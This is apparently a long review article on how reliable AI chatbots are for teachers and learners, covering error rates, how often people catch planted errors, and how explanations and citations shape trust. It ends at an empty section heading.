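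Many of the corrections concerned realism. One problem had seventh-graders shopping for curtain rods, which ChatGPT changed to posters after the teacher objected. Another problem needed half a coin. When a problem about a plane became one about a car, the teacher had to ask for a driver who obeyed the speed limit. In each case the arithmetic could have been correct, and someone checking only the answer key would have missed the flaw. Mathematical errors were less of a problem than in earlier studies, perhaps because the teachers started from published problems instead of asking for new ones.

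The teachers worked under favourable conditions. They had two hours of training, and researchers sat with them and asked them to explain their choices, which would make most people more careful. The researchers caution that having a teacher involved does not guarantee that the teacher will check anything. The time also adds up, since at four minutes per problem, a single alternative version of a ten-problem set would take 40 minutes.

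The paper and the news story both date from November 2026, but the teachers used GPT-4o, the same model as in the civics and biology audits. Publication takes so long that readers can tell little about a model's age from the paper's date, so those who want to know how chatbots perform now need to check the model's name first.

### Error rates in 2026

Early models made more errors. In spring 2023, Goodman, Handa and colleagues tried ChatGPT with pre-service primary teachers and found that a single prompt did not reliably produce accurate or realistic science plans (*Promises and Pitfalls*). *Opportunities and risks involved in using ChatGPT to create first grade science lesson plans* (Powell and Courchesne, 2024) describes a plan that included a fake resource. By the time of GPT-4o, accuracy was among the strengths of the German biology plans. These studies used different tasks, so they show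 that accuracy improved but not precisely by how much.

The most useful recent figures for school subjects come from Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*. They work for Campus AI, whose app makes practice exercises from topics or documents that students supply. Eight teachers of Advanced Placement (college-level) courses in US high schools rated 446 of the exercises. They rated 86.5% as good and 2.2% as factually incorrect. Most of the others were confusing or irrelevant, or had more than one valid answer.

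Exercises with more than one valid answer made up 3.6% of the total. A teacher should probably count these as errors too, since a pupil can answer correctly and still be marked wrong. Together with the factually incorrect exercises, they come to about 5.8%. If errors occur independently, a set of 20 exercises has a 36% chance of containing at least one factually incorrect exercise, and a 70% chance of containing at least one of either kind.

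A teacher using an open chatbot may get a worse error rate. A panel of AI models screened the exercises before the teachers saw them, and in normal use this screening rejects about 36% of candidates. Nobody reported how many of the rejected exercises were wrong, as opposed to dull or badly worded, so the unscreened error rate is unknown. The ratings are also somewhat uncertain, because only 37 exercises had more than one rater and agreement on these was moderate, at 0.54 on the same kind of scale as in the German study. The company was also evaluating its own product, although it published unfavorable figures as well as favorable ones.

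*A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can answer school science questions, which is a different skill from writing good exercises. Its benchmark has 1,078 middle-school and 1,150 high-school questions based on the Next Generation Science Standards, which many US states use. The study tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several of the smaller ones were highly accurate, and larger models were not consistently better. That is encouraging for schools that want to keep pupils' data on their own computers.

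However, AI was involved at every stage of this test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the questions and model answers, a panel of three other models approved them, and one of those three marked the nine models' responses. The researchers dropped the 89 questions on which the panel disagreed. This was a sensible way to remove faulty questions, but it may also have removed some that were hard for AI models in general, which would raise the scores. A test built this way is also unlikely to expose a misconception that all the models share.

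The researchers then had a former science teacher review the questions, which a 2026 model had written to match named standards. The teacher found that some did not fully match the standards, though the three other models used as judges had already approved every question on this point.

A chatbot commenting on a pupil's work can misstate what the pupil wrote. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) checked 1,000 replies to pupils' mathematical mistakes for errors such as using the wrong numbers from the problem or inventing details of the pupil's solution. GPT-5 scored highly, and the open baseline models did considerably worse. However, GPT-5 was also the judge, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured its own replies. Training a model to tutor better can also make it less accurate. The researchers trained several smaller models for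 this purpose, and one of them, GPT-4.1-nano, became less factually accurate after a final round of training on pairs of better and worse replies.

### What a teacher gets now

The civics and biology audits are probably too pessimistic about current models in some respects. *StudentBench* (2026), a study of AI tutoring for the GRE, a US test for admission to graduate school, had expert tutors compare pairs of AI-written lesson plans and practice problems. They judged the problems on difficulty, the accuracy of the answer keys, and how well each problem addressed the student's mistakes. The tutors tended to prefer Anthropic's models, particularly Opus. This shows that experts notice differences between models, so results for one chatbot shouldn't be generalized to all of them. But the comparisons only rank the models, so the preferred material could still contain errors, and a preferred lesson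 plan could still be full of recall questions.

None of these 2026 studies repeats either audit with a current model, so the exact shares, such as 45% of activities at the "remember" level, describe chatbots from 2024 and may be quite wrong for today's. There is more recent evidence of a gap between accuracy and teaching quality. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026) tested models on Nepal's school curriculum and found high accuracy in solving problems but lower scores for clarity and local relevance. It concludes that the models work better as encyclopedias than as tutors. Its leading models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also no longer new.

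One cause of poor material, largely regardless of the model's age, is a one-line prompt that leaves out which textbook the class uses, what the class covered last week and how exam questions are worded. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) describes a teacher who generated a test of 12 questions and found that only three or four matched the textbook. The others may have suited another class. The teacher kept using AI for tests but checked each one against the book. Another teacher warned that ChatGPT was "not an O-level teacher", because its explanations could go far deeper than the O-level syllabus required.

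A vice-principal in the same study restricted teachers' use of ChatGPT after an AI-assisted answer contradicted the prescribed textbook. Either could have been wrong, but pupils whose exam is based on the book have a practical reason to follow it. A grounded tool might prevent some of these mismatches. With an open chatbot, the teacher has to check the answer against the book. The teacher who had warned about O-levels also saw that this check could fail, because a chatbot can give incorrect content such a polished structure that someone without a good grasp of the subject would pass it on to the class.

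## What happens when a chatbot's errors go unnoticed

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, planted errors in a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and measured how often people noticed them. The participants were learners rather than teachers, but a teacher who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar topic is in much the same position.

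### 177 learners and a faulty statistics tutor

Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), published by the institute where Tiffany Li works, describes the experiment's set-up and main results. The researchers put the chatbot in an online learning environment similar to Coursera, a website that hosts university courses, and programmed it to make a specific factual error relevant to the topic participants were learning. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems. They could ask the chatbot for help whenever they wanted, and they also had an online textbook and search engines.

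Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems. The researchers told participants to report any issue they noticed and offered a small cash bonus for doing so. Few people who use a chatbot at home or at school have that much encouragement to check. Even so, participants had on average only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error.

When participants encountered chatbot errors, they got 25–30% of the practice problems right on average, while a comparison group whose chatbot made no errors got 60–66% of the same problems right. If learners who caught an error did as well as the comparison group, a rough calculation puts those who missed one at only about 21% right. These figures cover only problems affected by an error, so one bad reply would lower someone's results on a whole course by much less.

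Some participants may have noticed an error without pressing the button, so the true figure may be higher than 15%. But these participants could still have found the right answer in the textbook, and the low scores suggest that few did.

Undetected errors also harmed participants' self-efficacy, their belief in their own ability to succeed. A learner who trusts a wrong explanation and follows it to a wrong answer may well conclude that they are bad at statistics.

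Li and colleagues describe the study as quasi-experimental. In a full experiment, chance alone decides who gets the faulty chatbot, so any other differences between the groups should be due to luck. A quasi-experiment lacks some of the protection against such differences that this provides. One group might, for example, have known more statistics at the start. The researchers used Bayesian causal inference, which estimates the effect of a cause as a range of more and less probable values, and also interviewed and surveyed participants. A gap of 30 points or more is too wide for modest differences between the groups to explain, though its exact size is less certain than it would be in a randomised trial.

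The 15% figure describes people, so it will not go out of date the way a model's error rate does. But it depends on the errors the researchers chose, and real errors could be easier or harder to spot.

### Why checking failed

Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. This is a sensible way for experts to save time, because they know enough to notice most errors. But a learner who has never studied standard deviation won't know enough to notice a wrong definition. Learners with a misconception are worse off, because a reply that contains the same error will appear to confirm it.

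*VArsity* (2025) describes an engineering student whose class assignment was to analyse ChatGPT's mistakes in a problem about electrical power. The student first solved the problem without looking at ChatGPT's output, which is usually good advice, but got the same answer. The student knew this answer was wrong and so was unsure how to proceed.

Other participants in the statistics study accepted replies because they thought the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Li told Stevens News that chatbots can sound "very eloquent and confident", which makes them seem competent. Participants who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often. *ChatGPT as economics tutor* tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o1-preview on explaining 56 economic concepts and answering 25 multiple-choice questions. The newer models were very accurate, but ChatGPT presented all its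 answers with complete confidence, including the wrong ones, so users could not rely on its tone to spot errors.

Checking also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra work or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The same may apply to teachers who like a chatbot and have little time to check its answers before a lesson.

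People who miss a chatbot's errors tend to report that there were none. *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024) tested an AI tutor that answered questions about video lectures. Most participants said they had noticed no inaccuracies, but the lecture material was mostly new to them, so the researchers had two machine-learning experts check the replies. The experts judged 97.6% of the replies factually correct, and no participant had pointed out an error in the rest in their messages to the tutor.

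People are much better at noticing a chatbot's errors when they know the subject. In *When the Robotic Maths Tutor is Wrong*, 77 primary pupils in Years 3 to 5 worked with a robot that gave them maths answers from ChatGPT, some of them wrong. Most pupils in every year group could tell the right answers from the wrong ones, and those who could answer the questions correctly themselves were better at spotting the robot's errors. The children outdid adults who had a textbook and a cash bonus, but they were judging school maths, much of which they could do, while the adults were judging statistics they were still learning.

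People also catch more errors when they know there are errors to find. In *VArsity*, a university engineering class of 30 was assigned to find three errors made by ChatGPT o1, a 2024 model. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one, and seven, nearly a quarter of the class, found none. Together they found 50 of a possible 90, or 56%. Participants in the statistics study, who had to work out for themselves which replies were wrong, caught 15%. The two studies also differed in subject matter and students, so the instruction to look for errors can't account for the whole gap.

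The 15% average in the statistics study also covers people with quite different risks. People with less chatbot experience and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. Women and people who knew less about the subject had larger drops in their practice scores when they encountered errors. Two groups could therefore miss errors equally often, but one group's scores could drop more. Li suggests that some groups may need support designed around the reasons they struggle.

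### How many errors are left

A reader's catch rate and a chatbot's error rate together determine how many wrong answers get through. If a chatbot gives N answers, a share e of them are wrong, and the reader catches a share d of the wrong ones, then:

errors left = N × e × (1 − d)

If 10 of 100 answers are wrong and a reader catches 15% of errors, the reader will catch 1.5 errors on average and miss 8.5 (100 × 0.10 × 0.85). The table gives the results for other combinations.

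| Wrong answers in 100 | Reader catches 15% | Reader catches 50% | Reader catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.2 |

Switching to a model with half as many errors would cut the number of unnoticed errors from 8.5 to 4.25. To do as well with the old model, the reader would have to catch 57.5% of its errors, nearly four times as many as before. The engineering students caught about that share when assigned to find errors.

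More generally, lowering the error rate by one percentage point removes 1 − d wrong answers per hundred, and raising the catch rate by one point removes e. For the reader who catches 15% of errors from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, this is 0.85 against 0.10. Point for point, the better model helps more until the reader catches 90% of errors. After that, the better checker helps more. (This compares points, not costs. The model has only ten points to lose, while the reader has 85 to gain, and some of those may be cheap.)

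Teachers can often switch to a newer model, which may make fewer errors. In *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026) gave several models 70 multiple-choice questions from a university course on visual data analysis. A question counted as fully correct only if the model judged all four options correctly. Averaged over 12 ways of writing the prompt, GPT-4o got 61% of questions fully correct and the newer GPT-5.2 got 71%, so changing models would have removed about a quarter of the errors. If a reader catches 15% of either model's errors, they would have to catch 37% of GPT-4o's to miss as few as they would with GPT-5.2.

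To see how wrong answers affect people, the same researchers gave master's students a test along with GPT-4o's answers and explanations, deliberately including some questions that GPT-4o had got wrong. Seeing the answers did not generally improve the students' scores. The students had already covered the material in lectures and could compare the explanations with what they knew. A model that gets most questions right does not necessarily raise the scores of people who consult it.

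The formula assumes that readers correct every error they catch, which the student with the matching wrong answer could not do. It also treats the two rates as independent, although a better model may well lead people to check less. People who barely checked before would still benefit from the better model, but careful checkers could end up missing more errors. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 5% and readers stop checking altogether. In every 100 answers, a reader who used to catch 15% of errors now misses 5 instead of 8.5, while a reader who used to catch 90% now misses 5 instead of 1.

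Errors can also be more common in some feedback than the average rate suggests. In *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), two of the researchers screened 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on a mock statistics exam and found at least one error in 167 of them, or 7%. If students had caught 15% of these, 142 would have gone unnoticed. Errors appeared in 2.6% of the feedback on right answers and 11.1% of the feedback on wrong ones, so the students who most needed correcting were about four times as likely to get faulty feedback. They were presumably also the least able to recognize it. The researchers found no consistent pattern in the topics or types of task where errors occurred, so a teacher could not have prevented them by avoiding a few topics or tasks.

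### Shorter answers, hedged answers and lists of weaknesses

If people trust long, confident replies too much, developers could make the replies shorter or less confident. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested both changes in another quasi-experimental study of people learning a STEM subject.

The less wordy chatbot helped participants detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, probably because a step that doesn't follow from the one before is easier to see in a short reply. A false statement with no reasoning around it, such as a wrong date, looks equally plausible at any length. Shorter replies did not lead participants to use other resources more.

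The other chatbot always expressed uncertainty. Participants adopted fewer of its incorrect replies, but the effects on their learning were mixed. One likely reason is that a warning attached to every reply doesn't help readers tell which replies are wrong. If a chatbot hedges 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones in the same way, a reader who becomes wary and ignores 30% of them at random avoids three wrong answers but loses 27 right ones. This would look like a success if we measured only over-reliance, even though the reader now relies on the chatbot too little.

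Li and colleagues conclude that the signal needs to be more credible, and that learners who turn away from the chatbot need a way to stay engaged in learning. A selective warning would be much more useful. If the chatbot hedged only 20 of the 100 answers, and those 20 included eight of the ten wrong ones, a reader could look them up and remove most of the errors. That requires a model that can detect when it is likely to be wrong and flag those answers, but the usual ways of scoring models give developers little reason to build one.

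People can also learn in advance where a model tends to fail. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) examines why an earlier attempt to teach this did not make people more accurate. It uses two measures to decide whether a weakness is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that the weakness accounts for. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones for that type of question, so a ratio of 0.5 means one wrong answer for every two right. A weakness with low coverage is hardly worth remembering, and teaching one with a low error ratio would put people off a tool that usually gets such questions right.

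The researchers applied these measures to 4,900 maths problems linked to 49 US school standards, from kindergarten to eighth grade. They excluded one standard on which accuracy was zero. GPT-3.5-turbo had an error ratio of at least 0.5 on five standards, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one such standard, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. A teacher who never used GPT-4o for that standard would avoid about one in nine of its errors, a smaller share than the inattentive learners in the statistics study caught. If this pattern continues, lists of known weaknesses will become less useful as models improve, because the remaining errors will be more scattered.

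In a user study, teaching people a model's weaknesses made them better at predicting when it would fail. The study did not show the same benefit for the accuracy of the answers that people and the model reached together. The researchers point out that someone may correctly decide not to use the model for a question and still be unable to answer it. That person also needs another source for the answer, such as a good textbook in a teacher's case.

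Li suggests that chatbots that make errors might be best kept from students who are first learning a concept and introduced later, when students know the basics and are preparing for a test. A teacher in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* reached the same conclusion after two failed attempts to teach a topic with AI support. The lesson worked only once the teacher had gone back to the main textbook. From then on, the teacher read the textbook first and used AI after understanding the topic. This takes longer and makes the chatbot less appealing as a quick way into unfamiliar material. But it addresses the reason checking failed, because readers who know the basics can compare a chatbot's answer with what they already know.

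In *Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*, a doctoral dissertation on how adults use faulty AI material, Li (2025) also holds whoever deploys the material partly responsible. Earlier computer tutors, which date back to the 1970s, worked mainly from rules and knowledge that people had encoded. Material that AI generates from patterns in data is much more likely to contain mistakes, and Li argues for assessing its potential harm before students use it.

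### Whether teachers catch more

Teachers usually know more about a subject than beginners do, so they should catch more errors. Very little research has tested this. Existing studies of teachers mostly record their opinions of AI material or the changes they make to it. The most direct test would be to repeat Li and colleagues' experiment with working teachers.

Gat, Usher and Barak (2026) come fairly close to studying unnoticed errors in *Between scientific accuracy and technological innovation*. Sixty middle-school science teachers at a workshop at the Technion, a university in Israel, used ChatGPT to write questions at different levels of thinking, with answers. They then rated the results for scientific accuracy, clarity of language and fit with the curriculum, and explained their ratings in writing. The teachers consistently gave high ratings to questions that demanded only lower-order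 thinking, such as recall. They saw conceptual gaps and vague wording in the higher-order questions, but still valued them for encouraging reflection and connecting science to everyday life.

The teachers did not accept everything, and they were critical of the more demanding material, where one would expect a chatbot to have more trouble. But the study does not report what share of the errors they caught. The teachers generated the material during the workshop, so there was no fixed set of errors to find. If the chatbot gave a wrong answer to a simple question and the answer looked right, the teacher would have rated it highly for accuracy.

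The workshop conditions were also unusual. The teachers had a list of criteria, time set aside for judging, and colleagues to discuss the results with, none of which a teacher has when preparing a worksheet alone in the evening. In their reflections, the workshop teachers said that this kind of structured evaluation could improve teaching and help bridge differences in experience between teachers.

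Other studies record what teachers and tutors object to when they review AI output:

| Source | Reviewers | What they reviewed | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Tutors in a UK trial | 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM | 5 with factual errors (0.1%) |
| *Shiksha Copilot* | Curators of lesson plans | 7,744 blocks of content | 0.34% unusable, 3.53% in need of minor changes |
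| *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* | Maths teachers | Problems rewritten by AI | No mathematical errors in final versions |

These low figures could come from accurate models, from inattentive reviewers or from both. The true number of errors depends on the catch rate. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the tutors flagged five messages written by LearnLM, a Google model for teaching. One had the wrong number for the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and another contained the word "triangle" in Chinese characters. If the tutors caught 90% of errors, there were about six, or 0.15% of messages. If they caught only 15%, as the statistics learners did, there were about 33, or 0.9%. Either way, the messages were very accurate, so the result is reassuring about LearnLM, but it is little evidence of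 how well the tutors caught errors.

*Shiksha Copilot* (2025), a study of a lesson-planning tool for schools with few resources, reports that curators passed 96% of blocks as suitable. Some of those blocks may still contain false statements, because nobody compared the curators' verdicts with an independent list of factual errors. The blocks they found unusable mostly contained unfinished text or system error messages, which anyone would notice without knowing the subject. The curators did give priority to accurate content, and they rewrote many learning objectives that they found superficial.

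In *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026), teachers made 25 requests about mathematical vocabulary or clarity and 16 about the choice of numbers, such as changing 90% to 75%, so they were evidently reading the mathematics as well as the story. Pupils who later tried the problems still made 18 comments about unclear mathematics, including "the problem itself didn't make sense". An unclear problem is different from an incorrect one, but these comments show that a problem could still confuse pupils after an attentive teacher had reviewed it.

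Studies of future teachers mostly point to the importance of knowledge. *Collaboration with ChatGPT* (2025) studied pre-service primary teachers who used the chatbot to interpret pupils' answers, and concluded that effective use depended on knowing the subject, how to teach it and how LLMs work. In *ChatGPT-Based Simulation Helps to Develop the Pre-Service Mathematics Teachers’ Critical Thinking* (2025), Drushlyak, Lukashova and colleagues found that pre-service maths teachers sometimes noticed mistakes in ChatGPT's solutions, though "sometimes" is hard to compare with the 15% figure. They also found that repeated practice at checking helped the teachers' critical thinking.

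Some evidence also suggests that future teachers change little of what chatbots give them. *Unreflected Acceptance* (2023) describes a randomised trial by Küchemann and colleagues in which prospective physics teachers wrote tasks for pupils with help from either ChatGPT or a textbook. Those with ChatGPT used its tasks unmodified in 76% of cases. Some of those tasks may have needed no changes, though the model was an early one that made more mistakes than current models do. An author of a more recent school trial told FutureEd, an education think tank, that they suspect weaker teachers already working in schools are more likely to use AI material unchanged.

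Teachers' ability to recognise AI writing is better documented than their ability to notice a chatbot's errors, but it is a separate skill. In two experiments, *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024) found that neither 89 novice teachers nor 200 experienced ones could identify ChatGPT's texts among student essays.

Based on this evidence, the share of errors a teacher catches probably varies a great deal with the topic. Teachers working in their own subject are probably more like the primary pupils judging familiar sums, while those covering a colleague's class may be closer to the statistics learners. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving the same teachers two worksheets with planted errors, one in their own subject and one outside it.

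## What citations do to trust and to correct decisions

Readers who don't know a subject can still catch a chatbot's mistake by opening the page it cites. But a link can also affect readers who never open it, because it makes the answer look as if someone has checked it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes wording that refers to a source from a source the reader can inspect. If a chatbot writes that applications close on Friday "according to the agency's official notice", the reader can't check the date without a link to the notice.

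### Sixteen people using ChatGPT

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) examines how explanations and sources affect what people do with an answer. The researchers began in June 2024 by watching 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT-4o. Each person had to answer a general question, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo, a question about health or law, and a maths question. Participants could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked and open any sources it gave, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

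ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and people's final answers agreed with it in 33 of these. It was wrong in 13 cases, and people agreed with it in nine of these. They were about as confident when they agreed with a wrong answer (6.15 on a scale from 1 to 7) as when they agreed with a right one (5.97).

ChatGPT seldom gave sources unless people asked for them. In a second round, people tried the same questions again, and the researchers suggested follow-up prompts, including a request for sources. Over both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of these cases they had checked sources. One maths question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. One participant accepted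 its answer at first and noticed the mistake only after checking the sources.

In four of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer. These numbers are too small to prove anything, and the researchers used them only to decide what to test in a larger experiment.

### 308 people and an assistant called Theta

In August 2024, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 US adults online and gave each eight factual questions with two possible answers. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a fictional AI system that the researchers described as similar to ChatGPT. They had prepared the replies in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. The eight replies each person saw covered every combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three clickable sources. Theta was therefore right half the time, but the researchers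 didn't tell participants this.

| Theta's reply | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence when it was right (1–7) | Confidence when it was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who disagreed with a wrong reply got the question right. When Theta was wrong, people's accuracy was therefore 21.8% with the answer only, 17.2% with an explanation, 31.8% with sources and 23.1% with both.

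In the first row, people agreed with bare answers more often when the answers were wrong, because of how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted questions that people would need help with, so they tried 32 on a separate group of 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half got right. Guessing would give 50%, so people's intuitions on these questions tended to be wrong. One question was whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. Echidnas lay eggs too, but someone who has heard only of the platypus will say yes. When Theta wrongly answered "yes", it confirmed what many people already believed.

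The 78.2% therefore includes many people who would have given the same wrong answer without Theta. Participants did not give their own answers first, so the experiment can't distinguish these people from those Theta persuaded. But the questions were the same for every kind of reply, so comparing the rows still shows the effect of explanations and sources.

Adding sources to a bare answer reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and increased agreement with right ones by about six. The increase for right answers was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two effects was. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, so they persuaded people without helping them tell the two apart. Averaged over right and wrong answers, people's accuracy was 44.5% with the answer only, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with sources and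 51.5% with both.

Sources also made people more confident in their own final answers, even when Theta was wrong. This confidence was sometimes justified, because some people had opened a link and found that Theta was wrong. Others had probably just been reassured by the links.

Theta was wrong far more often than current chatbots are on most factual questions. If people responded the same way to an assistant that was right 90% of the time, they would get 63% of questions right with bare answers, 69% with sources, 72% with explanations and 74% with both. If they accepted every answer, they would get 90% right. With an accurate chatbot, explanations and sources would therefore help mainly by persuading people to accept right answers. This is only a rough projection, since people might trust a better assistant more, and few ordinary questions are as misleading as these.

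Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions that exposed the error. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. With only three contradictory explanations, other features of those questions could account for part of the gap.

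### Most people never opened a link

Of the 308 participants, 189 (61%) never clicked on a source, and 45 clicked on one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who were given links but opened none. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so opening links may not explain the whole difference.

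This happened even though all the links led to real pages that were relevant to the question and tended to be accurate. When Theta was wrong, the evidence against its answer was therefore often one click away. Many participants wrote that they had changed their answer because the source contradicted Theta. The experiment did not include fake or broken links, which Kim and colleagues warn might make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

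### Links that have nothing to do with the answer

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations, including irrelevant ones, affect trust. In March 2024, they had 303 people ask a GPT-4-based website ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Each citation was a number that showed its web address only when the person hovered over it. Some people got addresses from a web search based on the answer, while others got random addresses that had been found for other participants' questions.

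Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but that this gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random, leaving about 0.13.

The reduction in trust for random citations is probably overstated. People checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and on the rest, random and relevant citations looked the same. For these checks alone to lower average trust by 0.27 points, checking a random citation would have to lower trust by nearly three points. But answers with random citations that people checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all answers with citations. Much of the 0.27 may therefore be a chance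 difference between the groups. The analysis also treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes chance differences look more significant than they are.

People who checked a random citation trusted the answer about as much as people who had seen no citation, but they did not rate the chatbot's later answers any lower. More generally, people gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Doubt may have led them to check, or checking may have created doubt, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

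In a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults AI-written answers to nine search queries, on topics such as inflation, vaccines and gun control. Adding links made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them with a friend. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones, although people could click on them. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. It was clear for inflation, civilian oversight of police and jobs replaced by AI, but not for the other six topics.

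*Search Arena* (2025) found a similar pattern when users chose between answers from chatbots that search the web. Users preferred answers with more citations, and irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.27) increased preference almost as much as supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the answer had no significant effect on preference.

People may also judge a whole chatbot by its references. In Bouyzourn and Birch's *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, producing citations was among the tasks for which students trusted ChatGPT least. But students who trusted its citations more also tended to trust it more overall, and this correlation was stronger than for any other task. One computer science student at first trusted ChatGPT to gather information, but became more cautious after looking up its references and finding they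 did not exist.

These studies measured trust or preference, not whether people ended up with the right answer. Sohn, Hong and Park's *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot with six participants, is the only experiment here that combined irrelevant links with decisions. After opening a source, people adopted the chatbot's answer 58% of the time if the source matched it and 16% of the time if the source was unrelated. Half of the chatbot's answers were right whether or not the links matched, so people who opened unrelated links must have rejected many right answers. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the pilot shows how a bad link could mislead even careful readers.

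### How often the cited page fails to support the claim

The harm from bad citations depends partly on how common they are. Seo, Jeong and colleagues made the largest recent count in *Verified Misguidance* (2026). In March and April 2026, they put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten AI models with web search. They compared 761,495 citations with the pages they linked to. In 30.6% of cases, the answer misrepresented the page or made a claim the page did not contain. An AI model made the comparisons, and it agreed well with human judges on a sample.

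The rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 44.9% for the worst model, with GPT-5 at 42.3%. Part of this gap may come from the method. For some companies' models, including OpenAI's, the researchers took a window of two sentences around each citation, which could include a claim the link was never meant to support. Anthropic's and Google's systems marked the relevant passage themselves.

The researchers also judged whether each page was a suitable kind of source for the question. A personal blog might do for a cooking question but not for a medical one. They found 27.1% of citations unsuitable, and the models' ranking was partly reversed, with 8.0% of GPT-5's sources unsuitable compared with 30.1% of Claude Haiku's. A teacher who checks only that the page supports the claim could still rely on a poor source. On one question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same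 conclusion, but some cited the US National Institutes of Health and others marketing blogs.

Most answers had several citations, so most had at least one that was flawed. The share ranged from 71% to 96% depending on the model. These figures may not apply to typical school questions, because Seo and colleagues chose subjects where businesses have an interest in influencing the answers and left out the mathematics and history sites.

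A narrower definition of a bad citation gives much lower rates. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) counted a citation as bad only if the page contradicted the answer, not if it didn't mention the point. They tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models were trained, such as who runs a company or which club a footballer plays for. With live web search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had a contradictory citation in 2.6% of its answers. In a controlled test with the same search results for every model, rates ranged from 1.0% to 9.4%.

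Walters and colleagues also recorded what the models did before answering. Luna opened no pages in 53.6% of its live searches, relying instead on the short extracts in the search results. When asked whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, it searched once, opened none of the 18 results and said yes. Its citation looked authoritative because it linked to PayPal's own website, but the article was outdated and Chriss had been replaced five months earlier.

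Earlier figures were closer to those of Seo and colleagues. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that only 40–68% of citations from three AI search engines were accurate. The figure was 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode, which searches repeatedly before writing a long report. Rao and colleagues describe a benchmark in which citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The questions and definitions differ too much for these numbers to show whether citations have improved. Even in the better results, enough citations are bad that a link can't be treated as proof of a claim until someone has read the page.

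### Sixteen researchers checking answers

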